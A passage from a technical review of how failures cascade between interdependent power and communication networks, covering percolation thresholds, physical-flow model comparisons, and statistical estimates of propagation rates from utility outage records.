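The last column shows why testing resilience with a single standard scenario can mislead. A planner who ran the same simulation every year, removing a quarter of the substations, would see B decline from 50 to 41 percent over the first decade, which looks manageable. Once q passes about 0.64, the same scenario destroys B completely. The threshold moves steadily throughout, so it is the better figure to report.

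Near the threshold, a small difference in damage has a large effect. At q = 0.5, losing 28 percent of A leaves B with a giant component of 29 percent, but losing 29 percent of A leaves B with none. A then keeps a remnant of about 4 percent, because half its nodes don't depend on B.

If 30 percent of A fails at q = 0.5, B's giant component is 40 percent after the first round, then falls to 31, 26, 22, 18, 13, 4 and finally zero in successive rounds. The losses slow down in the middle before they speed up again. Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues (2020), in *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks*, point out that a small intervention during this slow stretch could stop the cascade. However, the model doesn't specify how long a round lasts. A round could take seconds if relays act on a lost signal, or a day if exchanges are running down their batteries, so operators would need the buffer times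 in the inventory to know whether they have time to act.

### How far the thresholds carry over

The figure of 0.208 is exact for the example and a poor guide to anything else. If both networks depend on each other equally, and the initial failure strikes both, the critical value for random networks is

$$q_c = 1 - \frac{\sqrt{2a + 1} - 1}{a}$$

according to Bashan, Berezin and colleagues (2012), in *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks*. For an average degree of 3 this is 0.45, more than twice as high.

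Geography shifts the figure the other way. Power lines mostly join places that are near each other, so Bashan and colleagues replaced the random networks with square lattices, in which each node links only to its four neighbours. They found that any q above zero made the collapse abrupt, so no level of dependence was safe. The share of nodes that must survive rose from 0.593 for uncoupled lattices to 0.826 for fully coupled ones. At q = 0.5 the lattices collapsed while about half the nodes still belonged to the giant component. When a lattice is near its own breaking point, a few more failures cut a great many nodes off from the giant component, and even weak dependence then passes back enough damage to complete the collapse.

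That result assumes that a node's partner can be anywhere on the map. With less random pairings, a critical q above zero returns, according to *The effect of randomness for dependency map on the robustness* (2015). In *Cascading Failures in Interdependent Lattice Networks* (2012), Li, Bashan and colleagues made every node depend on a partner within r lattice steps. At r = 0, partners sit in the same place, so the two lattices break identically and coupling adds no fragility. The pair becomes more fragile as r grows, until r reaches about eight, where the collapse also becomes abrupt. At larger r the pair is somewhat less fragile, but the collapse stays abrupt.

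*The mechanistic origin of branching-driven nucleation in abrupt phase transitions* (2026) again puts the change at eight steps and traces it to two ways that damage spreads. With dependencies of moderate length, a hole opens somewhere and grows outwards, while very long ones spread failures across the whole system at once. *Dynamics of cascades in spatial interdependent networks* (Gross, Bonamassa and Havlin, 2023) describes how, through the first mechanism, damage confined to one spot can spread until it destroys the whole network if its radius exceeds a critical size. That size doesn't grow with the network, so a large network is no safer than a small one against such local damage.

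q can therefore stay constant while the danger grows. If a utility moves its control servers from each substation to a regional data centre, the substations still depend on communications, but over a greater distance. The inventory should therefore give the location of both ends of each link.

Whether an abrupt collapse gives any warning also depends on geography. In random networks, the size of the giant component fluctuates more and more as the threshold approaches, which could in principle serve as a warning. *Early warning signals for phase transitions in networks* (2026) calculates susceptibility, a measure of these fluctuations, for networks with dependency links. But Gross and colleagues report that the giant component shows no such critical behaviour before a collapse caused by a growing hole.

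### Tracking q over time

Despite these difficulties, q is an attractive index because it is a percentage, it has a direction, and an increase in it is easy to understand. The calculation above needs the links within each network, the average degree that follows from them, a list of which node in A relies on which in B, and the two dependent fractions.

The dependent fractions are the hardest to get right, because q measures the fraction of nodes that would fail without their support, while most records show only which nodes are connected. Suppose a grid has 400 substations and 220 of them (55 percent) have a remote-control link. Finding q requires checking what each of the 220 would do if its link failed. Perhaps 60 would stop within four hours and another 40 within a day, once their batteries ran out. Then q is 0.15 for a four-hour communications failure and 0.25 for a one-day failure.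 In the worked example those values lie on opposite sides of 0.208, so a value of q means little without a stated duration.

Sampling adds more uncertainty. If the utility inspects 100 substations and finds that 20 depend on communications, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 0.04. The true share could reasonably be anywhere from 12 to 28 percent, which is too wide to identify the year q crossed a threshold. Reinspecting the same substations each year would show the trend better than drawing a new sample.

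The list of partners usually belongs to two companies, neither of which wants to publish it. *A Bayesian Approach for the Network Reconstruction of Interdependent Critical Infrastructure Systems* (2022) proposes using records of separate cascades to infer which nodes are linked. This could help where owners refuse to share maps, but it suits a fixed network better than a changing one. Large cascades are rare, so the records would have to cover many years, and the resulting q would be an average over those years rather than the current value.

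A planner who cannot measure q may be able to reduce its effect by reinforcing some nodes. *Eradicating Catastrophic Collapse in Interdependent Networks via Reinforced Nodes* (2016) models networks in which some nodes have enough backup to keep themselves and their neighbours working when they lose contact with the giant component. In two random networks, reinforcing 17.6 percent of the nodes in each rules out an abrupt collapse at any value of q. In the paper's example of networks with hubs, 8.6 percent is enough. These percentages come from the same idealised model, so they are better taken as evidence that partial backup can be very effective than as targets for real networks.

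### The objection from physics

In a percolation model, a node works if it has a path to the giant component. But electricity divides over all the available lines according to their resistance and reactance, so when one line fails, its load moves onto others, some of which may be far away. Those lines can then overload and trip.

Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, compared measures calculated from the graph alone with the size of simulated blackouts. They used 40 control areas from the grid that covers eastern North America, with 336 to 1,473 nodes each, and a standard 300-node test network. From each they removed up to ten nodes, chosen at random, by number of links, by greatest power carried, by least power carried, or by how many shortest paths ran through them. After each removal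 they calculated the average distance between nodes and the connectivity loss, which is the fall in the share of generators that a typical node can reach. They then measured the blackout using a model in which power rerouted, overloaded lines tripped and the simulator cut off customers where supply ran short.

On average, both the graph measures and the blackout model showed that targeted attacks do more harm than random failures. Ten random failures caused an average blackout of 20 percent, and removing the ten busiest nodes caused one of 72 percent. The match was poor for individual cases. Over all the simulations, the correlation between connectivity loss and blackout size was 0.477, so connectivity loss accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in blackout size. The correlation ranged from 0.138 for attacks on nodes with many shortest paths to 0.621 for attacks on nodes with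 many links. Many cases with a connectivity loss below 10 percent ended in very large blackouts. The measures also differed on which kind of attack was worst, which a utility needs to know when deciding how to spend a limited protection budget.

Neither of those measures is the giant component, so the study doesn't test percolation. LaRocca, Johansson and colleagues (2013) did so in *Topological Performance Measures as Surrogates for Physical Flow Models*, on a much smaller test grid of 24 nodes and 38 lines. They failed the nodes in 1,000 random orders and the lines in another 1,000, and compared nine simpler measures with a full model of alternating-current flow, which they had to treat as the truth because the grid was fictitious. The size of the giant component was too pessimistic in some scenarios and too optimistic in others. One reason for the pessimism is that when a grid splits into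 two islands, the percolation model counts the smaller one as failed, even if each island has enough generators for its own customers and nobody loses power.

Adding physical detail generally reduced the error, and even fairly crude detail helped. One method ignores electrical laws and assigns each generator's capacity to the nearest substations until none is left. For node failures, it predicted lost load significantly better than the purely graph-based measures. An analyst who knows each generator's output and each substation's demand therefore has little reason to rely on the giant component alone. The full model took about 3.5 seconds for a node-failure scenario, compared with 0.1 seconds for the simplest measures, and the gap widens on larger grids.

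The physicists have largely conceded this point. Valdez and colleagues, including Buldyrev and Havlin, who helped create the coupled model, write in a review that it "cannot be directly applied" to a power grid and its control system. They give the same reason as LaRocca's team, that a grid can work without staying connected as a whole, and add that operators can split a grid deliberately to stop a cascade. They present such models as a way to understand how collapse can happen and leave predictions for a particular system to engineers.

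### When more coupling lowers the risk

The physics objection so far concerns a single grid. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, extended it to coupled networks and found that greater interdependency could reduce the risk of cascading failure instead of increasing it.

They started with a model of the Polish transmission grid, which has 2,383 nodes and 2,886 lines. For the communication network, they copied the grid and rewired a tenth of its links at random, because real communication lines only roughly follow power lines. They then connected a share q of the grid's nodes to their counterparts in the communication network, varied q from 0 to 1, and disabled 5 percent of the nodes at random. Their measure of success was the probability that the grid could still serve at least half of its load, with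 each estimate based on 1,000 such failures.

Unlike the percolation model, their model simulated how the communication network helps control the power grid. Once every simulated minute, a control centre collected readings from all the nodes it could reach, calculated the smallest cuts in load and generation that would relieve the overloaded lines, and sent out commands to make them. They compared three versions of this arrangement with the percolation-style model.

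| Model | If a grid node loses power, its communication node... | If a communication node fails, its grid node... | As more nodes are linked, the system becomes... |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percolation-style | fails | fails | less robust |
| Ideal smart grid | keeps running on batteries | (does not arise) | more robust |
| Non-ideal smart grid | may fail, with a probability equal to the share of load cut | keeps running without remote control | more robust |
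| Vulnerable smart grid | may fail, as above | loses its load and generation at once | less robust |

In the ideal and non-ideal versions, the best value of q was 1, because a fully connected control centre could stop overloads from spreading. Korkali and colleagues repeated the test at q = 1 with four other network shapes, and coupling helped in all four in the non-ideal version. Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay (2014), in *Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks*, had argued for the same correction because the communication network exists to control the grid, so a fair analysis has to count that benefit.

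Parshani and Korkali disagree less than their headline results suggest, because they define q differently. Parshani's q is the share of nodes that fail without their partner, while Korkali's is the share that have a partner. The two coincide only when losing communications disables the grid node, as in Korkali's vulnerable version. In that version, more coupling did harm, as percolation theory predicts, but the harm was slight when the team measured the average load served instead of the probability of serving half. The team also calls this version unrealistic, because industry design standards are meant to keep a communication failure from causing a power failure.

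This is reassuring only to the extent that real equipment meets those standards. Unlike a real control centre, the simulated one also had readings that were always accurate, found the best response every minute, and never sent a wrong command. The benefit Korkali's team found is therefore an upper estimate, and the vulnerable version reasonably represents badly designed sites.

It makes sense to record both the share of nodes with a control link and the share that stop if the link fails. If the first rises while the second stays flat, the grid probably becomes safer, but a rise in the second is a warning sign. Engineers can find out whether a site stops without its link by unplugging the link during planned maintenance. For example, if the water utility's pumps switch to a simple float valve when the telecom link fails, the link adds nothing to q. The link does add to q if the pumps stop,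 or if they keep running on the last command until the tank overflows or empties. The same test applies to the learned scheduler, since a pump that can run without it depends on it much less than one that can't.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

A laboratory experiment now supports percolation theory's prediction of abrupt collapse. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could test the theory on real infrastructure, because researchers cannot control it, so they used two superconducting networks stacked with a layer between them that blocks electricity but conducts heat. Each network on its own loses superconductivity gradually as it warms, but when stacked they heat each other and both lose it abruptly at the same temperature. *Multilayer network science* (2025), a review of the field, treats the experiment as confirmation of the theory. The experiment does confirm that mutual dependence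 can turn a gradual failure into a sudden one in a physical system, but it doesn't show whether power grids and their control systems depend on each other in that way.

The review *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* (2025) describes a model in which large cascades of shed load are least common at an intermediate level of connection between two networks. A plausible explanation is that a few links let a strained network pass on some of its load, while many links expose it to its neighbour's problems. Korkali's team looked for an intermediate optimum in their own results and found none, since the best q was always 0 or 1.

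Even the physical models may be too simple, because most treat the grid as a series of steady states, one after each failure. Brandner, Hellmann and colleagues (2026), in *Nodal Braess's paradox and inertia destabilization with dynamic node and line failures*, also simulated the swings in frequency between those states, and let both nodes and lines fail. They found that making individual nodes better at withstanding disturbances could lead to larger cascades. High inertia, which engineers usually welcome because it resists changes in frequency, could also enlarge cascades unless other properties of the grid changed to match. Hardening substations one at a time to lower q could therefore backfire, which is a reason to test such a plan in a model of the whole grid first.

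Two simulations from the University of Nevada, Las Vegas base the initial damage on real outages. *Data-Calibrated Climate Outage Stress Testing for Joint Power-Communication Networks* (Graham, Webster and colleagues, 2026) used 525,360 US outage records from 2015 to 2023 to set the scale of four storm scenarios, then applied the scenarios to a standard 118-node test grid with a communication network laid over it. The combined network had 446 components, each of which could be working, degraded or failed. Logical rules determined how the state of one component affected another.

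The scenarios damaged between 16 and 37 of the 107 substations. Failures spread to only 18 to 25 more components and stopped within three rounds. The mildest storm caused the largest spread. In the worst case, the system retained about 60 percent of its function. It did not collapse suddenly as two random networks do, but the model's design explains much of the difference. The communication network had backup routes to two control centres, so most nodes had an alternative when a partner failed. The rules also left out power flows, so no line could overload. Graham's team notes that the three-round limit is specific to this network.

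The second simulation concerns which components to protect. In *Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation*, Ganbold, Webster and Roy (2026) identified counties that suffered severe outages year after year, grouped them into 21 regions, and used the regions to set the damage in the same kind of model. In the most damaging scenarios, communication components failed at about 2.5 times the rate of power nodes. They then ranked components by how much protecting each one would reduce the damage, and compared this ranking with one based on the graph alone.

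The two top-15 lists shared 12 components and had the same node in first place, but only two positions matched. The team present this mismatch as evidence that outage data change the priorities. However, a utility protecting 15 sites would choose mostly the same ones from either list, and a utility protecting three would choose two of the same. Neither team compared its simulated cascades with real ones, which would require records of how real outages unfolded, failure by failure.

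## Estimating how far failures spread from outage records

When a high-voltage line goes out of service, the transmission company logs which line it was, the minute it went out, and whether the outage was planned or automatic, meaning that equipment disconnected the line without anyone deciding to. North American companies report this data to NERC, and utilities in several other countries collect similar data. Ian Dobson, an electrical engineer at Iowa State University, and his co-authors have used such logs to estimate the propagation rate (λ), the average number of further outages that each outage in a cascade leads to.

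The percolation models predict collapse from a map of the network, whereas λ is estimated from records of its past outages. A utility could calculate λ every year at almost no cost. But a modest change in λ takes years to detect, and a run of stormy weather can raise it even if coupling stays the same.

### Sorting outages into cascades

Outage logs don't show which outage caused which, so *Estimating the Propagation and Extent of Cascading Line Outages From Utility Data* (Dobson, 2012) groups outages by their start times. An outage that begins more than an hour after the previous one starts a new cascade. Within a cascade, outages less than a minute apart form one generation, and a longer gap starts the next. *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2016) explains the two limits. Operators usually finish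 responding to an outage within an hour, and protective equipment, including the devices that switch a line back on automatically, finishes within a minute.

They illustrate the rule with a real cascade, whose times they changed to protect the utility:

| Outage starts | Minutes since previous outage | Generation |
|---|---|---|
| 15:22 | – | 1 |
| 15:25 | 3 | 2 |
| 15:27 | 2 | 3 |
| 15:37 | 10 | 4 |
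| 15:37 | 0 | 4 |
| 15:49 | 12 | 5 |
| 15:57 | 8 | 6 |

The two outages at 15:37 belong to the same generation because the log doesn't record which came first. If the next outage on the grid began at 17:10, it would start a new cascade.

The main data set comes from the Bonneville Power Administration, whose grid lies mostly in Washington and Oregon. It contains 10,942 automatic outages over 14 years from January 1999, which the rule groups into 6,687 cascades. The rule counts a cascade even if it stops after one generation, as 84 percent did. The other 1,098 produced a total of 2,426 later generations.

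### The propagation rate

The estimate of λ is a simple ratio:

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{outages in the second and later generations}}{\text{all outages}}$$

The numerator counts "children", the outages that followed earlier ones. The denominator counts every outage, because any outage could have had children. Statisticians call this ratio the Harris estimator. Dobson, Kim and Wierzbicki (2010), in *Testing Branching Process Estimators of Cascading Failure*, modified it for simulated cascades that reach a maximum number of components, because a cascade appears to slow down when no components are left to fail.

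Branching process theory underlies this ratio. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages With Multi-Type Branching Processes* (Qi, Ju and Sun, 2017) describes the simplest version, in which each outage independently produces a random number of outages in the next generation, with an average of λ. If λ is below 1, every cascade dies out, and each initial outage leads on average to 1/(1 − λ) outages in total, including itself. That is 1.25 when λ is 0.2 and 2 when λ is 0.5. *Using Transmission Line Outage Data to Estimate Cascading Failure Propagation* (Ren and Dobson, 2008) applies the process to nine years of records from a grid of about 200 lines to predict the total number of outages from the initial ones.

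In the published counts for Bonneville, each of the 2,426 later generations contains at least one outage, so at least 2,426 of the 10,942 outages were children. Each of the 6,687 cascades needs at least one initial outage, so at most 4,255 were children. Dividing both limits by 10,942 puts λ between 0.22 and 0.39 over the 14 years.

### Testing for a change

As an invented example, suppose a utility of this size records 1,125 outages in one period, 225 of them in later generations, and 1,170 in a second period, 270 of them in later generations. λ rises from 225/1,125 = 0.200 to 270/1,170 = 0.231. Both periods had 900 initial outages, so the 45 additional outages in the second all come from greater spread.

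Chance alone could explain much of this rise. If the number of children follows a Poisson distribution, the usual assumption for counts of rare independent events, its standard deviation is the square root of the count. The standard errors are √225/1,125 = 0.0133 and √270/1,170 = 0.0140, and the standard error of the difference is √(0.0133² + 0.0140²) = 0.0194. The rise of 0.031 is about 1.6 standard errors, and a gap at least that large would appear about one time in nine if nothing had changed, so the utility can't conclude much from it.

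The number of outages needed in each period to detect a given change reliably is

$$n = \frac{7.85\,(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)}{(\lambda_2 - \lambda_1)^2}$$

where 7.85 is the usual constant for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. For a rise from 0.200 to 0.231 this gives about 3,500 outages per period. Bonneville recorded 782 automatic outages a year, so each period would have to last about 4.5 years, and the comparison would need nine years of records.

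| λ rises from 0.200 to | Outages needed in each period | Length of each period at 782 outages a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.220 | 8,200 | 10.5 years |
| 0.231 | 3,500 | 4.5 years |
| 0.250 | 1,400 | 1.8 years |
| 0.300 | 390 | 6 months |

If the utility already has decades of stable records for comparison, detecting the rise in λ to 0.231 requires only about 1,900 outages in the new period, but these still take 2.4 years to accumulate. This delay makes it much harder to judge automation. If a supplier retrains a grid controller every three months, only about 195 outages occur between versions, and λ would have to jump from 0.20 to about 0.35 for a comparison of two successive versions to detect the change reliably.

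These times are also optimistic, because the Poisson assumption treats every outage as independent. Outages in the same storm tend to have similar numbers of children, which makes λ vary more from period to period. If the variance is twice the Poisson value, every figure in the table doubles. A utility can measure this variation by resampling whole weeks from its own log, with replacement, and recalculating λ each time, for several hundred samples.

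### Why one rate is not enough

A single λ also assumes that a cascade in its fifth generation is no more likely to continue than one in its first. Dobson (2018), in *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric*, found otherwise in the Bonneville data. The number of generations in a cascade, G, closely follows a Zipf distribution,

$$P[G = k] = \frac{1}{\zeta(s)\,k^{s}}$$

where ζ(s) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The fitted slope s is 3.02. With that slope, a cascade has a 17 percent chance of going beyond its first generation, a 38 percent chance of continuing from the second to the third, and a 52 percent chance of continuing from the third to the fourth. The few cascades that get going are therefore much harder to stop than the average suggests.

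Dobson proposed s itself as an index of propagation. A lower value means a flatter slope and more long cascades.

| Conditions | Slope index (s) | Chance that a cascade reaches ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.0 | 0.5% |
| Storms | 2.2 | 3.7% |
| No storms | 3.1 | 0.4% |
| June to September | 2.9 | 0.6% |
| Other months | 3.2 | 0.3% |
| 3 to 8 p.m. | 2.7 | 1.0% |
| Other hours | 3.1 | 0.4% |

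The afternoon figures are the most interesting for coupling because the lines are the same at 5 p.m. as at 5 a.m., but the grid carries more power and long cascades are more than twice as likely.

The index needs less data than a direct count of large cascades. Dobson, Carreras and Newman (2013), in *How Many Occurrences of Rare Blackout Events Are Needed*, calculated that estimating the probability of a rare event to within a factor of two, with 95 percent confidence, takes 11 occurrences. Bonneville has about 478 cascades a year, of which two or three would reach ten generations, so 11 of them would take over four and a half years to accumulate. The slope uses every cascade, and 1,000 cascades are enough to estimate it to within 0.16 and the chance of a large cascade to within a factor of 1.5. Dobson's paper gives 1.3 years as the time needed for 1,000 cascades, but it divides by 782, the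 utility's yearly number of outages. At 478 cascades a year, it takes 2.1 years. This reduction in time also depends on the straight line holding for cascades longer than any on record.

### Storms, repeats and coincidences

The sorting rule treats any outage that follows another within an hour as a consequence of it. Some of these outages are unrelated to the earlier one, and the number of unrelated ones can change from year to year.

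Weather is the largest problem. When a windstorm crosses a region and brings down ten lines in two hours, the rule will usually record one long cascade, even if no line had any effect on another. This is common-mode coupling, and in a list of start times it looks the same as propagation. Suppose λ is always 0.15 in fair weather and 0.35 in storms. If 25 percent of outages happen in storms in the first period and 40 percent in the second, the overall λ rises from 0.20 to 0.23. The whole rise in the worked example could therefore come from a stormier few years, with no change in how the grid passes on failures. The remedy is to calculate λ separately for storm and non-storm cascades and compare each type only with the same type in other periods. Dobson made this separation for the slope by matching outages to US government storm records for the same weather zone.

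Some of the difference between the storm and non-storm figures must be real propagation, because a grid that has already lost four lines to wind is more likely to overload a fifth. Outage times alone are not enough to determine how much of the difference is propagation and how much is storm damage that resembles it.

In the 2016 analysis, 23 percent of the steps from one generation to the next were repeats, in which the same line came back into service and tripped again within the hour. A repeat is bad for customers, but the failure hasn't spread. A utility could raise or lower λ through repeats alone by changing its automatic reclosing settings, so it makes sense to calculate λ with and without repeats.

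Coincidental outages can inflate λ. At 478 cascades a year, a new one starts on average every 18 hours. If cascades started at random, about 5 percent would have an unrelated outage begin within the following hour, and the rule would merge the two. About 25 outages a year would then be wrongly counted as children, adding about 0.03 to λ, as much as the change the utility was trying to detect. The share grows with the number of outages in the log. λ would therefore rise if a company merged with its neighbour and combined the two logs, or if its ageing lines failed more often, even with no change in how failures spread.

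Using location as well as time reduces these errors. Ahmad and Dobson (2026), in *Extracting Resilience Events from Utility Outage Data*, represent each outage as a cylinder, with a disk on the map as its base and the outage's duration as its height, and put two outages in the same event if their cylinders overlap. They cap the height so that a single week-long outage does not merge all the others that week into one event. In Massachusetts utility records for 2013 to 2023, the ten largest events found by this method closely matched documented major storms. A chain of neighbouring outages can still link two distant ones, so the size of the disk needs tuning.

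The method suits local distribution networks, where trees and wind cause most damage. On a transmission grid, a distance limit would exclude real propagation. In the 2016 analysis, only 17 percent of steps between generations went to a neighbouring line, while 60 percent went further, and half of all steps covered more than 100 miles of line. Some of these long jumps must come from coincidence or wide storms, but engineers expect others from the physics, since a lost line's power can overload lines far away. In the first 18 line outages of the 10 August 1996 blackout in the western United States, successive outages were about three substations apart on average, and some were six apart.

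### Spread within a single minute

The one-minute rule can't show how failures spread within a minute. Dobson, Maldonado and Anitescu (2025) studied this faster spread in *The statistical spread of transmission outages on a fast protection time scale*, using 19 years of Bonneville records and 12 years from New York's grid operator. They grouped connected lines that went out in the same minute into patterns. In both systems, 93 percent of patterns involved a single line. In Bonneville's, 5 percent involved two lines and 2 percent involved three or more, and New York's figures were almost the same.

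They suggest using the slope of this distribution as a separate index, which is 4.09 for Bonneville and 4.17 for New York. A lower value again means wider spread. If the index fell from 4.1 to 3.8, the chance that an initial outage takes out four or more lines would rise from 0.59 to 0.94 percent. The index combines outages from all causes. Dispatchers most often attributed Bonneville's patterns of three or more lines to lightning and trouble on a neighbouring system, at 15 percent each, followed at 12 percent by remedial action schemes, which are automatic responses programmed in advance to protect the grid. An earthquake caused one of the largest patterns.

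Anyone who uses λ to study automation needs this second index, because faster coupling can make λ fall. Suppose that 45 of the 270 later-generation outages in the second period followed their parents by five minutes because an operator had to act first. If an automatic controller then takes over and the same 45 follow within 20 seconds, the rule places them in the same generation as their parents. If those parents were all in the first generation, λ drops from 270/1,170 = 0.231 to 225/1,170 = 0.192, although the same lines went out and the 45 outages followed sooner.

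### Which lines pass failures on

λ describes the whole grid, and an engineer with money for three upgrades needs to know where to spend it. Zhou, Dobson and colleagues (2020), in *A Markovian influence graph formed from utility line outage data*, address this with an influence graph, in which an arrow from one line to another means that an outage of the first tends to precede an outage of the second. The arrows follow the outage history and often join lines that have no substation in common.

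They explain the method with four invented cascades on a grid of three lines.

| Cascade | First generation | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Line 1 | Line 3 | Line 2 |
| 2 | Line 2 | Lines 1 and 3 | – |
| 3 | Line 3 | Line 1 | – |
| 4 | Line 1 | – | – |

The probability of moving from state i to state j is the number of times j followed i, divided by the number of times i occurred:

$$P[i,j] = \frac{N[i,j]}{\sum_j N[i,j]}$$

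Line 1 went out on its own three times, in cascades 1, 3 and 4. Line 3 followed once and the cascade stopped the other two times, so the arrow from line 1 to line 3 has a probability of 1/3. The pair "lines 1 and 3" counts as a separate state, which avoids a problem with earlier influence graphs, which required guessing which line in such a pair caused the next outage.

The chance that a cascade continues rises as it goes on, so Zhou and colleagues use different probabilities for early and late generations. They calculate which lines are most likely to be out in a cascade that has already lasted a long time. The model can estimate how much upgrading these critical lines would reduce the chance of a large cascade, but nobody has yet compared that estimate with a grid's outage record before and after such an upgrade. The model also assumes that the next generation depends only on the current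 one, although a grid that has lost twelve lines over three hours is surely weaker than one that has lost two.

The outage record contains too little data to track changes in the graph's individual links. The Bonneville network has 614 lines and so about 376,000 possible arrows, but 14 years of outages produced only 2,426 steps between generations, or one for every 155 arrows. Zhou and colleagues partly compensate by pooling the later generations and using Bayesian methods, which pull estimates from sparse data towards the average. A utility that wants to measure change could build one graph from the whole record to find the critical lines, then compare λ over time for that group only. The group must be large enough to produce several hundred outages in each period, or the comparison will have the problem shown in the detection table.

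Zhou's team also lists bad weather across the grid as one cause of long arrows. Two lines on opposite sides of a mountain range may fail in the same storms every winter, in which case strengthening one would not protect the other.

### Spread between kinds of failure

A water utility that wants to know how often power failures become telephone failures needs a separate rate for each pair of systems. The multi-type branching process that Qi and colleagues describe provides this. With two types of outage there are four rates, which form a matrix:

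$$\Lambda = \begin{pmatrix} \lambda_{11} & \lambda_{12} \\ \lambda_{21} & \lambda_{22} \end{pmatrix}$$

Here λ₁₂ is the average number of type 2 outages that each type 1 outage produces directly. If type 1 is power and type 2 is telecoms, λ₁₂ measures how strongly telecoms depends on power, and λ₂₁ measures the reverse. An interdependency exists when both are above zero.

Estimating the matrix means deciding which parent caused which child. Qi and colleagues use an algorithm that starts with guessed rates. Suppose one generation contains two power outages and one telecom outage, and the next contains one telecom outage. If every rate starts at 0.5, the algorithm attributes two thirds of the new outage to the power outages and one third to the telecom outage, because there are twice as many power outages. It divides every outage in the record this way, calculates new rates from the totals,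 and repeats until the rates settle. This works only if the mix of outages varies between cascades, because no algorithm could separate the effects of power and telecom outages that always occurred together in the same proportions.

The largest eigenvalue of the matrix replaces λ, and cascades always die out if it is 1 or less. Suppose, for example, that each power outage causes an average of 0.2 further power outages and 0.3 telecom outages, and each telecom outage causes an average of 0.2 further telecom outages but no power outages. The largest eigenvalue is 0.2, so cascades die out, but it would also be 0.2 if power outages caused no telecom outages. It therefore doesn't measure how strongly power failures spread to telecom.

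| | Telecom outages cause no power outages | Each telecom outage causes 0.1 power outages |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Power outages per initial power outage | 1.25 | 1.31 |
| Telecom outages per initial power outage | 0.47 | 0.49 |

In the first column, telecoms depends heavily on power, but the eigenvalue is the same as if the two systems were unconnected. Coupling raises it only when failures can return to the system where they started. A monitoring report therefore needs both the eigenvalue, which measures how close the systems are to a runaway cascade, and the off-diagonal rates, which measure how much damage one system does to the other.

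Qi and colleagues also give a shortcut that ignores types and divides the total number of children by the total number of outages. If every cascade began with a power outage, this would give 0.42 in the first column, twice the true eigenvalue. The shortcut is risky whenever dependence runs mainly one way, so the full matrix is worth the extra work.

They tested the method on simulated cascades in a 118-node test grid, using three types of failure: line outages, disconnected customers and isolated substations. The grid was closer to the critical value when the model included the links between these types. They suggest using the same approach for links between electricity and communications, gas, water or transport. That would need a combined log of failure start times from several companies, and the closest substitute so far is a collection of newspaper reports.

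### Large events, two years at a time

The latest work partly gives up on separating propagation from weather, and tracks the size of the resulting events instead. Ahmad and Dobson (2026), in *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system*, used six years of records from a utility in the northeastern United States. They define a large event as one with at least ten outages and add up the logarithms of the sizes:

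$$\text{index} = \frac{1}{\text{years}} \sum_{i} \ln\!\left(\frac{N_i}{9.5}\right)$$

where Nᵢ is the number of outages in large event i. An event with 95 outages adds 2.3 to the sum and one with 950 adds 4.6. Without the logarithm, a single storm could swamp several years of data, since the largest event on record had 1,540 outages. The logarithm cuts the number of large events needed for 10 percent accuracy from 1,090 to 199, and so the time needed from almost 12 years to about two.

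| Years | Large events | Average log size | Annual index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 196 | 0.766 | 75.1 |
| 2013–14 | 200 | 0.726 | 72.6 |
| 2014–15 | 209 | 0.682 | 71.3 |
| 2015–16 | 228 | 0.629 | 71.7 |

The index fell from 75.1 to 71.7, which is only about a third of a standard error. It stayed nearly steady because large events became more frequent but smaller on average, and a utility that published only the annual index would miss both trends. The fall in average size between the first and last rows is about two standard errors, so it is probably real, but it is not conclusive because there were four rows to choose from.

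The index measures how well the grid withstood the weather it happened to face. It counts a hundred trees falling on a hundred separate lines the same as one fault that spreads to a hundred lines, so it suits decisions about tree trimming much better than questions about coupling. Ahmad and Dobson use it that way, and find that events caused mainly by trees contribute 45 of the 71.5 points over the six years, compared with fewer than 10 for events that the utility attributed to weather.

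### Cascades between sectors

No regulator appears to keep a joint log of power, water and telephone failures to the nearest minute, so researchers have used news reports. Eric Luiijf and colleagues in the Netherlands built a database of serious infrastructure failures around the world and updated it daily from media reports. It held over 2,375 incidents when they first analysed it in *Empirical Findings on Critical Infrastructure Dependencies in Europe* (Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2009), and over 4,500 by the time of *Empirical findings on European critical infrastructure dependencies* (Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2010), which covers data to June 2009. Both papers looked for patterns in the European incidents and found that fewer sectors start cascades than many dependency models suggest, and that the media reports hardly ever describe an interdependency.

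Van Eeten, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues (2011) presented the argument to policymakers in *The State and the Threat of Cascading Failure Across Critical Infrastructures*. In the news reports, cascades between sectors were not rare, followed a few one-way paths out of energy and telecommunications, and mostly stopped quickly. Many experts had described them as rare, catastrophic and hard to predict. Stergiopoulos and colleagues, who set their five-link limit partly because of these findings, add that the cascades were mainly cross-sectoral. This makes sense because almost every other sector buys electricity and communications directly, so a failure in either can reach many users in one step.

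If the paths really do run one way, the matrix example suggests that damage to other sectors can be large and grow from year to year while the largest eigenvalue stays low and the risk of a runaway cascade hardly changes. Van Eeten and colleagues conclude that the findings weaken the case for more intrusive government oversight, but the evidence can't support going that far. Most cascades on the Bonneville grid also stop quickly, and researchers study them because of the long ones, about one in 200. A few thousand incidents can be enough to describe the ordinary cascade well and still include very few of the kind that governments fear.

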